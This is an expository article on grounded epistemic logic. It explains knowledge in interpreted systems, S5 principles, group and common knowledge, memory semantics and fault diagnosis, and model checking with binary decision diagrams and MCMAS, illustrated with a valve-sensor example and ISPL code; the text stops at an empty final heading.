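# Grounded epistemic logic: defining and model checking what agents know

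## Knowledge defined by an agent's state

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with statements about what someone knows, such as "Ann knows that the door is locked" or "Bob does not know whether Ann knows it". It began in philosophy. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) trace the idea of a formal analysis of knowledge to Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the early 1950s, and name Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as the first book on the subject. In the early 1980s computer scientists began using the same logic to reason about networks of machines, and they gave "knows" a more definite meaning than the philosophers had needed.

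Grounded epistemic logic came out of that work. In this logic, an agent, which may be a program, processor, robot or person, knows a fact if the fact holds in every state the system can reach in which the agent's own state is the same as it is now. Because this definition doesn't refer to thoughts or reasoning, a program given a description of the system can check whether a claim like "the agent asserts p only if it knows p" is true.

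### Possible worlds and the principles of S5

This builds on possible-worlds semantics, which *Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (2023) credits to Rudolf Carnap, Stig Kanger, Hintikka and Saul Kripke, working in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In this theory, an agent with incomplete information cannot tell which of several possible worlds is the actual one, and it knows whatever is true in all of them.

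A card game from Fagin and colleagues' book illustrates this. The deck has three cards, A, B and C. Two players get one card each and the third stays face down, so there are six possible worlds. Suppose player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. Player 1 sees only the A, so he considers two worlds possible, one where player 2 has B and one where player 2 has C. He knows that player 2 holds B or C, but not which. To work out what player 1 knows about player 2's knowledge, we also need to keep worlds in the model that player 1 can rule out, such as the one where he holds B and player 2 holds C. Player 1 thinks player 2 may hold C, and if player 2 did, she would think it possible that player 1 has B.

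A Kripke model generalizes this picture. It consists of a set of worlds, a labelling that fixes which basic facts hold in each world, and, for each agent, a relation that links every world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. Logicians write K p for "the agent knows p", adding a subscript when there are several agents. K p is true at a world when p is true at every world the agent considers possible there.

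In the card game, every world has a link to itself, links run in both directions, and if u links to v and v links to w, then u links to w. A relation with these three properties is called an equivalence relation. When every agent's relation is an equivalence relation, knowledge obeys five principles, together known for historical reasons as S5.

| Principle | In plain words | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
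| Distribution | An agent that knows p, and knows that p implies q, knows q | Any relation will do |
| Generalisation | An agent knows whatever is true in every world of the model | Any relation will do |
| Truth | Whatever an agent knows is true | Every world links to itself |
| Positive introspection | An agent that knows p knows that it knows p | Links chain |
| Negative introspection | An agent that does not know p knows that it does not know p | Links chain and run both ways |

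Philosophers have long counted the truth principle as the main difference between knowledge and belief, since beliefs can be false. Distribution and generalisation are harder to accept for any real reasoner, because they make an agent know every consequence of what it knows (logical omniscience). Both hold whatever relation is chosen. Fagin and colleagues say that no single account of knowledge, including S5, is the right one, and that different applications call for different accounts.

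### The objection that the worlds may be nobody's

A Kripke model can link worlds in any way, which is useful for studying the logic but awkward for describing a machine. Sergot (2008), in *‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic*, reports a common criticism that nothing ties the worlds of a Kripke model to the states of a computer system, and that nobody has a clear idea of what the relation between worlds stands for. Theorems about the logic then lose most of their use, because one cannot tell which systems they are about.

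*Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (Wooldridge, 2000) turned the complaint into a requirement that a theory of agents be computationally grounded, meaning that it can be interpreted in terms of some concrete computational model. Wooldridge held that without such an interpretation, nobody may claim that the theory expresses properties of real systems. In a grounded semantics for knowledge, therefore, the states of a concrete system fix the meaning of K, and the modeller does not choose a separate relation.

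*What Can Machines Know?* by Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) gives an example that supports this worry. Two robots, Alice and Bob, first observe their environment and then only exchange honest messages, and they never forget anything. Let p be "it is raining in San Francisco". Suppose Alice does not know whether p is true, but knows that either p is true and Bob knows it, or p is false and Bob does not know that it is false. This state is consistent with all five S5 principles and has a Kripke model, but the two robots can never reach it.

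To see why, suppose p is false. Then neither robot knows that it is false. But Bob could send the message "I do not know p", from which Alice would conclude that p is false. The pair would then have discovered the weather by talking, although neither had any information about it. That cannot happen, so p must be true. The same argument applies in every situation Alice considers possible, so Alice knows p, which contradicts the starting point.

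Now let p be "the line between us works". Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, so he knows that the line works. Alice does not know whether her message arrived, but she knows that either the line works and Bob knows it, or the line is down and Bob cannot tell whether it is down or she sent nothing. The first pair could not reach this pattern of knowledge. Whether a Kripke model describes a possible state of knowledge thus depends on facts about the system that the model leaves out.

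### Building an interpreted system

The widely adopted remedy is the interpreted system, which derives the possible worlds from a description of the machine. In *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, Lomuscio and Penczek (2007) trace it to independent work by Rohit Parikh and R. Ramanujam, by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, and by Stanley Rosenschein.

An agent must report whether a valve is open. It cannot see the valve, but it has a sensor that either works or is stuck at "open". A working sensor gives the valve's true position, and a stuck one always reads "open".

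The first ingredient is the agent's local state, which is everything the agent has available at a given moment in the model. In this example, that is only the reading. A more complicated agent's local state might include the values of its variables or a database of facts. The environment's state contains everything relevant that belongs to no agent, which here is the position of the valve and the condition of the sensor.

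A global state is a snapshot of the whole system, made up of the local states of all the agents and the state of the environment. Two readings, two valve positions and two sensor conditions would give eight combinations, but the sensor's behavior excludes four of them. For instance, a working sensor never reads "closed" when the valve is open.

| Valve | Sensor | Reading (the agent's local state) |
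|---|---|---|
| open | working | "open" |
| closed | working | "closed" |
| open | stuck | "open" |
| closed | stuck | "open" |

A run is one possible complete history of the system, given as a sequence of global states, one for each moment. The run space is the set of all runs that the model allows. For larger systems, the modeller specifies which actions each agent may take in each local state and how the agents' joint actions change the global state. These rules and the starting states determine the runs. In the valve example, the system may start in any of the four global states, so all four are reachable, and later changes to the valve or the sensor make no difference as long as the reading follows the same rule. A labelling specifies which basic facts are true in each global state. For example, "the valve is open" is true in the first and third rows of the table, and "the sensor is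 stuck" is true in the third and fourth. An interpreted system is a set of runs together with a labelling.

Two situations are indistinguishable for an agent when it has the same local state in both. The definition of knowledge needs nothing more:

K p holds for an agent in a global state g if p holds in every reachable global state where the agent has the same local state as in g.

This definition keeps the old possible-worlds clause. The agent's state determines which worlds the agent considers possible, so the modeller can no longer adjust the links between worlds by hand.

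The reading "closed" occurs in only one reachable global state, in which the valve is closed and the sensor works. Both facts hold in every reachable state with that reading, so the agent knows both.

The reading "open" is less informative. Three global states produce it, and in one of them the valve is closed and the sensor is stuck. The agent therefore does not know that the valve is open, even when it is open and the sensor works, because the agent would get the same reading if the valve were closed and the sensor stuck. It does know the weaker fact that the valve is open or the sensor is stuck.

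K p requires p to hold in every reachable global state where the agent has its current local state. The actual global state is one of these, so K p implies p. The two introspection principles follow from grouping the reachable global states by the agent's local state. If p holds throughout a group, K p is true everywhere in the group, so the agent knows that it knows p. If p fails anywhere in a group, K p is false everywhere in it, so the agent knows that it does not know p. For example, when the reading is "open", the agent knows that it does not know that the valve is open.

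Sergot states the theorem that the S5 principles, one set for each agent, hold in all interpreted systems, and that every formula true in all such systems follows from these principles. Narrower classes of interpreted systems can satisfy additional axioms. The two weather-watching robots belong to such a class, and Fagin, Halpern and Vardi worked out its additional axioms.

The truth principle covers only situations inside the run space. Suppose an engineer is confident that the sensor never sticks and leaves the last two rows out of the model. Each reading then belongs to a single global state, so the agent knows that the valve is open whenever the reading is "open". If the sensor on the real valve does stick, that knowledge claim is still true of the model but false of the plant. Knowledge in this sense is always relative to a run space, and its grounding depends on how well the modeller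 has listed what can happen.

### An outside observer's attribution

The definition came from people who designed protocols, the rules by which separate computers exchange messages. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses 1990, first version 1984) points out that designers had always talked about what computers know. They would say, for example, that once the sender of a packet receives the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can discard it. The formal proofs, however, did not mention knowledge. Halpern and Moses made this informal talk exact by identifying a system with the set of its possible runs.

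Sergot's notes contain a small protocol of this kind. A sender wants to pass one bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages but never corrupts them. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends acknowledgements forever. Leaving out the channel, there are six reachable global states. For each value of the bit, either the receiver has nothing yet, or it has the bit and the sender has no acknowledgement, or the sender has its acknowledgement too. Once the sender has the acknowledgement for a 0, its local state occurs in only one global state, and the receiver has the 0 there. The receiver's local state, "I have a 0", occurs in two global states, and the bit is 0 in both. So the sender knows that the receiver knows that the bit is 0. The receiver does not know that the sender knows this, because the receiver's local state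 was the same before the acknowledgement arrived.

K p means that the agent's state carries enough information to establish that p is true. Someone outside the system, typically the designer, determines this from the full set of runs. The components do not reason about one another, so the sender needs no code to represent the receiver's knowledge. Fagin and colleagues are willing to ascribe knowledge to a wire in this sense.

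This way of ascribing knowledge is a choice, as its proponents acknowledge. Halpern and Moses write that there is no unique correct answer to what it means for a processor to know a fact, and they mention an alternative definition under which a processor knows only what appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. One tradition in artificial intelligence similarly ascribed knowledge on the basis of sentences or other data structures in memory. The external definition suits a designer who asks whether an agent has enough information to act on. It is less suitable for an agent that must answer questions about what it knows, since the agent's state may contain information that the agent cannot extract. Algorithmic knowledge was defined for that case.

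### What groups know

When there are several agents, K can be nested to describe what one agent knows about another's knowledge, as in the bit protocol. Three notions of group knowledge also become useful. Everyone in a group knows p when each member knows p. The group has distributed knowledge of p when its members could deduce p by pooling what they know. Formally, p must hold in every reachable situation that no member can distinguish from the actual one. Common knowledge of p means that everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end.

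Suppose a second agent, a technician, can see whether the sensor works but sees neither the valve nor the reading. If the valve is open and the sensor works, neither agent knows that the valve is open, because the first cannot rule out a stuck sensor and the technician cannot rule out a closed valve. But only one global state is compatible with both their local states, and the valve is open in that state, so they have distributed knowledge that the valve is open.

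The agents have little common knowledge in the same situation. A fact p is common knowledge if it holds in every global state that can be reached by any number of steps between states that some member of the group cannot distinguish. The first agent cannot distinguish the three states with the reading "open", and the technician cannot distinguish the two states with a working sensor. These steps connect all four rows of the table, so only facts that hold in all four are common knowledge, for example that the valve is closed if the reading is "closed".

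Coordinated action depends on common knowledge, which Halpern and Moses illustrate with a classic example from Jim Gray. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured. General A sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B now will not attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, and the same problem recurs with every further message. Each delivery adds one level of "knows that the other knows", but attacking together requires all the levels at once. Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages can create common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed.

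A single public event can create common knowledge. In the puzzle of the muddy children, two children, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces to both that at least one child is muddy. Both already knew this, but Alice did not know that Bob knew, because she thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud. After the announcement, she knows that he knows. So when the father asks who can tell whether they are muddy and Bob answers no, Alice can infer that Bob sees mud on her.

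### Adding time

Knowledge changes as a system runs, so the logic borrows operators from temporal logic to describe the changes. "Always p" means that p holds now and at every later moment of the run, "eventually p" that p holds now or at some later moment, and "next p" that p holds one step later. "p until q" means that q comes true at some point and p holds up to then. Adding K to these operators, read along a single run, gives LTLK. In CTLK, which Lomuscio and Penczek use, each operator also specifies whether it applies to all continuations of the present state or to at least one.

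The order of "knows" and "eventually" matters. An agent that knows something will eventually happen has information about the future now, while an agent that eventually knows something may get that information only later. Suppose the channel in the bit protocol never loses every message. The sender then knows from the start that the receiver will eventually have the bit, but it knows that the receiver has the bit only after getting the acknowledgement.

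For the valve, "always, if the reading is 'closed', the agent knows that the valve is closed" is true on every run. "Always, if the valve is closed, the agent will eventually know that it was closed at some time" is false if the model allows a run in which the sensor is stuck throughout, because the agent then sees only "open". So far the agent has had only its present reading. Memory, a record of past readings, would let it know more.

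Both formulas are about a system with only four global states, so a person can check them by hand. Model checking automates this. A program takes a model of a system and a formula, and computes whether the formula is true in the model. Because an interpreted system derives knowledge from reachable states, the formula can contain K as well as the temporal operators, and the program needs no information about the agents beyond the description of how the system runs.

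## Memory: what an agent keeps from its past

The valve agent in the last section loses each reading when the next one arrives. Some real devices work that way, but many keep a log or at least have a clock, and this changes what they know.

Suppose the plant follows two further rules. The sensor either works for the whole run or is stuck for the whole run. The valve is open from moment 0 to moment 9, and from moment 10 on it may open or close at any step. Consider an agent that reads "closed" at moment 15 and "open" at moment 20. If it remembers the earlier reading, it can infer that the valve is open at moment 20, because a stuck sensor never reads "closed" and so this sensor must work. At moment 5, an agent that can tell the time knows that the valve is open without remembering any readings, because the valve can't close before moment 10.

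### Four local states from one machine

An agent's observation is whatever reaches it at a given moment. The valve agent's observation is the reading, which so far has been its whole local state. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) keeps the machine fixed and builds the local state from the agent's observations in three ways. In observational semantics, the local state is the current observation. In clock semantics, it is the current observation together with the number of the current moment. In synchronous perfect recall, it is the full list of observations from moment 0 until now, so the agent can tell the time from the list's length.

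Under the fourth choice, asynchronous perfect recall, the agent remembers the order of the states it has been in, but not how long it stayed in each. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, define this by taking the sequence of the agent's states and deleting immediate repetitions. An agent that was in the states a, a, b, a, a therefore has the history a, b, a.

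The definition of K stays the same, and only the meaning of "the same local state" varies. The table compares a situation at moment m of one run with a situation at moment n of the same or another run. The valve is open in both cases, and the last two columns show whether the agent knows that it is.

| Semantics | The agent cannot distinguish the two situations when | Moment 5, every reading "open" | Moment 20, "closed" at moment 15, "open" now |
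|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | the current observations are equal | no | no |
| Clock | m = n and the current observations are equal | yes | no |
| Synchronous perfect recall | m = n and the observations are equal at every moment up to m | yes | yes |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | the lists of observations up to m and up to n are equal after deleting immediate repetitions | no | yes |

The observational agent fails both times because the sensor may be stuck, and knowing that it is moment 20 doesn't rule this out. The agent with memory but no clock fails at moment 5 because its list contains the single entry "open", and the list would be the same at moment 12 if the sensor were stuck and the valve were closed.

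Adding something to the local state can only split groups of indistinguishable situations into smaller ones. So an agent that knows a plain fact (one that doesn't itself mention knowledge) under observational semantics also knows it under the other three, and synchronous perfect recall gives the most knowledge of plain facts. This doesn't hold for knowledge about one's own ignorance. Witzel (2010), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators*, points out that an agent with perfect recall keeps all its information but not all its knowledge. For example, if it knows that it does not know p, it loses that knowledge when it learns p.

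The clock also affects how knowledge carries over from one moment to the next. Halpern and colleagues show that with synchronous perfect recall, an agent that knows p will hold at the next moment will know p at that moment. This fails without a clock. Let p be "the system has taken at least one step". At moment 0 the agent knows that p will be true at moment 1. But if its observation stays the same, its local state is the same at both moments, so it does not know p at moment 1. A weaker principle still holds without a clock: if an agent knows p will always be true, it will always know p.

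Engineers who build fault detectors for spacecraft face this choice. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) uses a form of asynchronous perfect recall in which the observer keeps a log of the events it sees. The log omits steps without a visible event, so histories of different lengths can look the same to the observer. A repeated event appears twice in the log, whereas Halpern and colleagues would merge the repetition. To make the system synchronous, Bozzano and colleagues add a visible "tick" event to steps with no other visible event.

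Their example is a pair of battery-powered sensors. With the tick, an observer that knows a battery's initial charge and discharge rate can compute the expected charge at every moment, so it can tell that something is wrong if a "battery low" signal comes too early. Without the tick, it cannot tell that the signal is early.

### A fault that shows for one step

To express what an observer knows about the past, we need one more temporal operator. "Once p" means that p holds now or held at some earlier moment of the run.

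*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system whose observer normally sees a signal at every step. A run may contain one fault, which the observer cannot see directly. The signal is missing at the step when the fault happens, then returns at the next step and stays on for the rest of the run.

At the fault step, the observer knows about the fault under all four semantics, because the signal is never missing in a fault-free run. One step later, an observational observer sees the signal, as it would in a fault-free run, and no longer knows that there was a fault. An observer with a clock doesn't know either, since the fault-free run has the signal at that moment too. An observer with perfect recall still knows, because its list of observations contains the gap, and every run that produces the same list contains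 a fault.

This knowledge lasts for the rest of the run. Suppose an observer with synchronous perfect recall knows at moment 8 that a fault has occurred, and at moment 30 it cannot distinguish some other run from the actual one. Its lists of observations in the two runs agree up to moment 30, so they also agree up to moment 8. The other run must then have had a fault by moment 8, or the observer would not have known of one at that moment.

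Bollig and colleagues use this to connect knowledge with diagnosers from engineering. A diagnoser with delay D is a rule that switches an alarm on or off based on the observations so far. It must keep the alarm off as long as no fault has occurred, and keep it on from D steps after any fault onward. They prove that such a rule exists exactly when, under synchronous perfect recall, it is always true that if a fault occurs, then within D steps the observer knows that a fault has occurred.

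The formula requires this knowledge at only one moment within the D steps, and perfect recall guarantees that the knowledge lasts. The equivalence does not hold under observational semantics. In the example, the formula is still true with D = 0, but an alarm that is on whenever the observer knows of the fault would switch off after one step.

In other systems memory makes no difference. Bollig and colleagues also consider a system in which the signal stays on during the fault, so faulty and fault-free runs look the same forever and no observer ever knows of the fault. In a third system the fault also goes unseen at first, but a different signal later replaces the usual one permanently. Even a memoryless observer knows of the fault from that time on, because the new signal occurs only in faulty runs. The change may take arbitrarily long, so no fixed delay D is always long enough for the observer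 to learn of the fault.

### Fitting the past into finite memory

An observer rarely needs the whole list. In the one-step fault example, a single bit is enough if the observer sets it when the signal is missing and never clears it. If the modeller makes this bit part of the observer's local state, the observer keeps its knowledge of the fault while the model still uses observational semantics. For the valve agent, a bit that records whether the agent has ever read "closed" gives the right answer at moment 20, and a counter that stops at 10 gives the right answer at moment 5.

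Memory of this kind multiplies the number of local states. One bit can double it, and a counter from 0 to 10 can multiply it by eleven. If n different observations are possible, an agent that stores its last k observations has up to n^k local states, so storing ten readings of a two-state valve gives up to 1,024. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu, 2020) puts the limit on memory into the logic instead of the model. It defines a variant of CTLK for agents with bounded recall and extends an existing model checker to handle it.

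No fixed amount of memory is enough for perfect recall in general. Halpern and colleagues note that an agent may have infinitely many different histories, and each needs its own local state. From moment 10 the valve can open and close forever, so the list "open, closed, open, closed" can grow without limit even after deleting repetitions. With the one-step fault, only five lists are possible after deleting repetitions, so finite memory is enough. With a clock there are always infinitely many local states, because the list grows at every moment. Huang and van der Meyden point out that a program that chooses actions by testing what an agent knows may therefore have no implementation with finitely many states under perfect recall.

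For a single agent, however, a finite set can replace the list. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) uses an information set, which contains the states the system could be in, given everything the agent has observed. Each update replaces every state in the set with its possible successors and removes those that don't fit the new observation. After the reading "closed", the valve agent's set contains only the state with a closed valve and a working sensor. At the next step the valve may be open or closed, but the sensor still works. If the reading is now "open", only the state with an open valve remains, so the agent knows that the valve is open.

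A system with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of this kind, so the four combinations of valve and sensor give at most 15. Clock semantics allows a similar construction. Huang and van der Meyden (2010), in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, drop the clock value and pair each state with the set of states the system could be in at that moment. The resulting model may be exponentially larger than the original.

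Information sets are enough for questions about the present and future, but not for questions about the past, because two histories can end in the same state when only one of them contained a fault. To handle "once", Bollig and colleagues track additional information about the past alongside each state. Checking what agents know about other agents' knowledge requires still larger structures and much more computation.

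### Agents that never learn

Under perfect recall, if an agent cannot distinguish two situations, it went through the same local states on the way to both. The corresponding condition on the future is called no learning. It requires that if an agent cannot distinguish two situations, it will go through the same local states after both, again ignoring immediate repetitions. Such an agent never rules out a run that it now considers possible. The valve agent does learn, because a "closed" reading rules out every run with a stuck sensor.

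Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to work by Richard Ladner and John Reif on blindfold games, where a player follows a fixed plan and is unsure only about the timing. An older definition by Halpern and Vardi was weaker. It required only that, for each later situation in one run, the other run contain some later situation the agent cannot distinguish from it. Suppose the agent's local states are a, b, c, b, c and so on in one run, and a, c, b, c, b and so on in another. The agent cannot distinguish the two runs at the start. The older definition counts the agent as not learning, because b and c keep recurring in both runs. The newer one does not, because the order differs. The two definitions agree when the system is synchronous or the agent has perfect recall.

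If agents do not learn, share a clock and start from a single initial state, they all consider the same situations possible at every moment, so they know the same things.

### When the way of observing changes

All of this assumes that an agent observes the system the same way throughout a run. In practice, a user may gain access to hidden files, or a sensor may fail. Barrière and colleagues add an operator to temporal-epistemic logic that means "the agent now observes the system in manner o". They record each switch and when it happens. Two histories are indistinguishable if they have the same length and their states at every moment look the same under every manner of observing that the agent used at that moment.

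One example has two levels of security clearance. A user who stays at either level never learns a certain secret. But in one run, a user at the first level has narrowed the current state to 4 or 5, while a user at the second level would have narrowed it to 5 or 6. If the first user then switches levels, only state 5 remains possible, and the secret is true there. The system should therefore not let users change level.

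In a second example, a system must keep recognising faults after it loses a sensor. It may succeed even if it would have been unable to recognise them had it lacked that sensor from the start, because the sensor may have supplied decisive information before it failed. Without memory, the system would lose that information, and only its current way of observing would matter. Barrière and colleagues also show how to remove the new operator by building the switches into the model, which makes the model larger.

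### Which memory to give the agent

Whether the valve agent knows at moment 20 that the valve is open depends on the semantics. If the device stores only its current reading, there is a strong case for the observational answer, that it doesn't know. The device is in the same state as it would be with a stuck sensor and a closed valve, so no program running on it could act differently in the two cases. Saying that it knows the valve is open would credit it with information it has lost. A local state is by definition everything the agent has available. Observational semantics takes this definition literally, and the model should include memory only if the device has some.

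Perfect recall suits questions about what anyone could infer from the agent's observations. An engineer choosing sensors, for example, wants to know whether the readings are sufficient for any monitor. Synchronous perfect recall gives the most knowledge of plain facts, so if the agent does not know p under it, more storage or better software will not help, and the engineer needs different sensors. Someone protecting a secret should also assume that an eavesdropper remembers every observation. With observational semantics, a system could pass a secrecy check even though an eavesdropper who recorded past observations would learn the secret.

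If a model gives an agent less memory than it has, we can wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't know something, and if the model gives it more, we can wrongly conclude that it does. A designer checking that an agent reports "the valve is open" only when it knows this should model the agent's actual storage, because with perfect recall the check could count readings the agent no longer has.

It can be hard to list all of that storage. Many systems use clocks, for example to stop waiting for a reply after a fixed time, and Huang and van der Meyden argue that observational semantics is too weak to capture the information in clock values. The modeller must also decide whether a log that the agent can read back belongs to the agent or to its environment. It is even less clear what counts as memory in a neural network.

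Witzel attributes the difficulty to the purpose of the model. A model may describe an agent's internal workings or only the modeller's outside view of the agent, and what it means for the agent not to lose information depends on what information the modeller ascribed to it. He compares the idea that an agent with perfect recall remembers the states of knowledge it has been in with the idea that it never again considers possible a history it has ruled out. The two ideas are equivalent when knowledge satisfies the S5 principles, but they can differ under weaker principles, such as those for beliefs that may be false. When they differ, which one is right depends on the situation being modelled.

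## Checking knowledge by machine

A model checker can work out where an agent knows something once the run space and the agents' local states are fixed, as long as the model has finitely many states. The method is simple enough to follow by hand on the valve example.

### Labelling states from the inside out

Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, describe the standard method, the labelling algorithm. It first finds the reachable global states by starting with the initial states and repeatedly adding every state the system can move to in one step, until there are no new ones. Then it splits the formula into parts and, working from the innermost part outwards, computes the set of reachable states where each part is true. The set for "not p" contains the reachable states outside the set for p, and the set for "p or q" combines the sets for p and q.

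For K p there are three steps:

1. Take the reachable states where p is false.
2. Add every reachable state where the agent has the same local state as in one of those.
3. Return the reachable states that remain.

In a state that remains, p holds in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from it, which is the definition of K p.

To run this on the valve, let "closed/stuck" stand for the state with a closed valve and a stuck sensor, and likewise for the other three. "The valve is open" is false in closed/working and closed/stuck. No other state has the same reading as closed/working, which is "closed", so that state adds nothing. The reading in closed/stuck is "open", which is also the reading in open/working and open/stuck, so it adds both. The set now contains all four states, so "the agent knows that the valve is open" holds in none of them.

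| Formula | Where the part inside K is false | After adding indistinguishable states | Where the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (valve open) | closed/working, closed/stuck | all four | nowhere |
| K (valve closed) | open/working, open/stuck | the three with reading "open" | closed/working |
| K (valve open or sensor stuck) | closed/working | closed/working | the three with reading "open" |

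Without the two stuck states, "the valve is open" is false only in closed/working. The agent can tell that state apart from open/working, so K (valve open) holds in open/working.

The restriction to reachable states affects the answer as well as the speed. If step 2 also admitted the impossible combination of an open valve, a working sensor and the reading "closed", the agent would no longer know that the valve is closed when the reading is "closed".

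The temporal operators are checked in a similar way. Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, points out that K behaves like "next p on every continuation", with the relation "has the same local state as" in place of "can move in one step to". For "always p", the algorithm starts with the states where p is false, repeatedly adds the states that can move into the set in one step until the set stops growing, and returns all the other states. For example, K (valve closed) holds in closed/working, so "if the reading is 'closed', the agent knows that the valve is closed" holds in all four states, and so does the same statement with "always" in front. The system satisfies a formula when the formula holds in every initial state.

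Checking common knowledge also takes repeated steps. The technician from the earlier example sees whether the sensor works, but not the valve or the reading. Let p be "the valve is open or the sensor is stuck", which is false only in closed/working. In the first round, the algorithm starts with closed/working and adds every state that either agent cannot distinguish from it. This adds only open/working, which the technician cannot distinguish from closed/working. Both agents know p in the two stuck states, which are still outside the set. The second round adds them, because the valve agent gets the reading "open" in both, as in open/working. The set now contains all four states, so a third round adds nothing and the algorithm stops.

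So the valve agent knows p in three states, both agents know it in two, and it is common knowledge in none. The algorithm always stops, because the set never shrinks and there are finitely many states. A set that another round leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. Raimondi describes the same computation using the equivalence that p is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both that p is true and that p is common knowledge.

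### Storing sets of states as decision diagrams

Listing the states one by one soon becomes impossible, because every yes-or-no variable can double their number. A hundred variables allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. Model checkers such as MCMAS therefore store a set of states as a formula that is true of exactly its members. The valve example needs three variables: v for "the valve is open", w for "the sensor works" and r for "the reading is 'open'". The four reachable states are those in which r is true exactly when v is true or w is false.

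A binary decision diagram is a compact way to store such a formula. It starts as a tree that tests the variables one after another and ends each branch in "in the set" or "not in the set". For three variables, the tree has seven tests and eight endpoints. The program then merges identical parts and removes tests whose outcome makes no difference. For the valve, the diagram tests v, then w, then r. If the valve is open, the diagram goes straight from v to the test "is the reading 'open'?". A closed valve with a stuck sensor leads to the same test, so the diagram needs only one copy of it. The finished diagram has four tests and two endpoints.

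The size of a diagram depends on the order in which it tests the variables. The valve diagram has six nodes, but it would have seven if it tested r first. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be with the formula "a₁ and b₁, or a₂ and b₂, and so on up to aₙ and bₙ". A diagram that tests all the a's before any of the b's has to keep track of which a's were true, so it needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes. One that tests each a just before its partner b needs only 2n + 2. For twenty pairs, that is about two million nodes against 42. Finding a good order is hard, so many tools rearrange the variables as they run.

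The program can combine two diagrams, or take the complement of one, without listing the states. Step 2 of the method for K is also simple. MCMAS removes every variable outside the agent's local state, which leaves a condition on the local state alone, and then intersects the result with the reachable states. In the valve example, removing v and w from the diagram for "the valve is closed" leaves both readings possible, so step 2 returns all four reachable states.

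### MCMAS and its input language

MCMAS ("model checker for multi-agent systems") is an open-source program that Lomuscio and colleagues date to 2003. It checks formulas about individual knowledge (K), group knowledge, branching time and the abilities of groups, and it can restrict agents to strategies that depend only on what they observe. It uses observational semantics, so anything an agent remembers must be stored in its variables.

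Users describe the system in the Interpreted Systems Programming Language, ISPL, which closely follows the definition of an interpreted system. For each agent, the user lists variables, whose values make up the local state, and possible actions. A protocol gives the actions allowed in each local state. An evolution section gives the next local state, depending on the present one and on what all the agents do. Agents see each other's actions but not each other's variables, although the environment can make some of its variables visible. Here is the valve example in ISPL, with comments after the double dashes:

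```
Agent Environment
  Vars:
    valve  : {open, closed};
    sensor : {working, stuck};
  end Vars
  Actions = {show_open, show_closed};  -- what the sensor displays
  Protocol:
    valve=closed and sensor=working : {show_closed};
    Other : {show_open};               -- a stuck sensor always shows "open"
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    valve=open if valve=open;          -- nothing changes during a run
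  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Monitor                          -- the valve agent
  Vars:
    reading : {open, closed};          -- its whole local state
  end Vars
  Actions = {report_open, report_closed};
  Protocol:
    reading=open   : {report_open};
    reading=closed : {report_closed};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    reading=open   if Environment.Action=show_open;
    reading=closed if Environment.Action=show_closed;
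  end Evolution
end Agent

Evaluation                             -- names for the basic facts
  valve_open   if Environment.valve=open;
  valve_closed if Environment.valve=closed;
  reads_open   if Monitor.reading=open;
  reads_closed if Monitor.reading=closed;
end Evaluation

InitStates                             -- the four possible global states
  (Environment.valve=closed and Environment.sensor=working
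    and Monitor.reading=closed)
  or ((Environment.valve=open or Environment.sensor=stuck)
    and Monitor.reading=open);
end InitStates

Formulae                               -- AG means "always, on every run"
  AG(reads_closed -> K(Monitor, valve_closed));  -- true
  AG(reads_open   -> K(Monitor, valve_open));    -- false
end Formulae
```

MCMAS derives the situations the Monitor considers possible from the variable "reading" and the reachable states, so the program does not list them. If the modeller adds "and Environment.sensor=working" to both alternatives under InitStates, the two stuck states are no longer reachable and the second formula becomes true.

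### Counterexamples and fairness

When a formula is false, MCMAS can produce a counterexample. For K p, it picks a reachable state where p is false and the agent's local state is the same as in the state being checked. For the second formula above, it could show the state open/working together with closed/stuck, where the Monitor has the same reading but the valve is closed. If the formula contains temporal operators, the counterexample may also have to include the steps that lead to the failure. MCMAS displays the counterexample as a tree because it may need to follow several branches.

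Some counterexamples don't matter because they depend on events that would not happen in practice. For example, the ISPL version of the bit protocol lets the environment block messages at every step, so in some runs nothing ever arrives. To exclude these runs, the user can add a fairness constraint, a condition that must hold infinitely often along a run. Lomuscio and colleagues require that the channel transmit in both directions infinitely often. The channel may still lose any number of messages, but it cannot block them forever.

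Fairness constraints also affect what agents know, because MCMAS interprets every operator, including K, using only the fair runs. Suppose a modeller adds the constraint "the sensor works infinitely often" to the valve program. In that program, a stuck sensor stays stuck for the whole run, so every run with a stuck sensor is unfair. Without those runs, the Monitor knows that the valve is open whenever it reads "open", even at the first moment of a run, although the constraint seems to be only a mild assumption about the long run.

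### What MCMAS could handle in 2015

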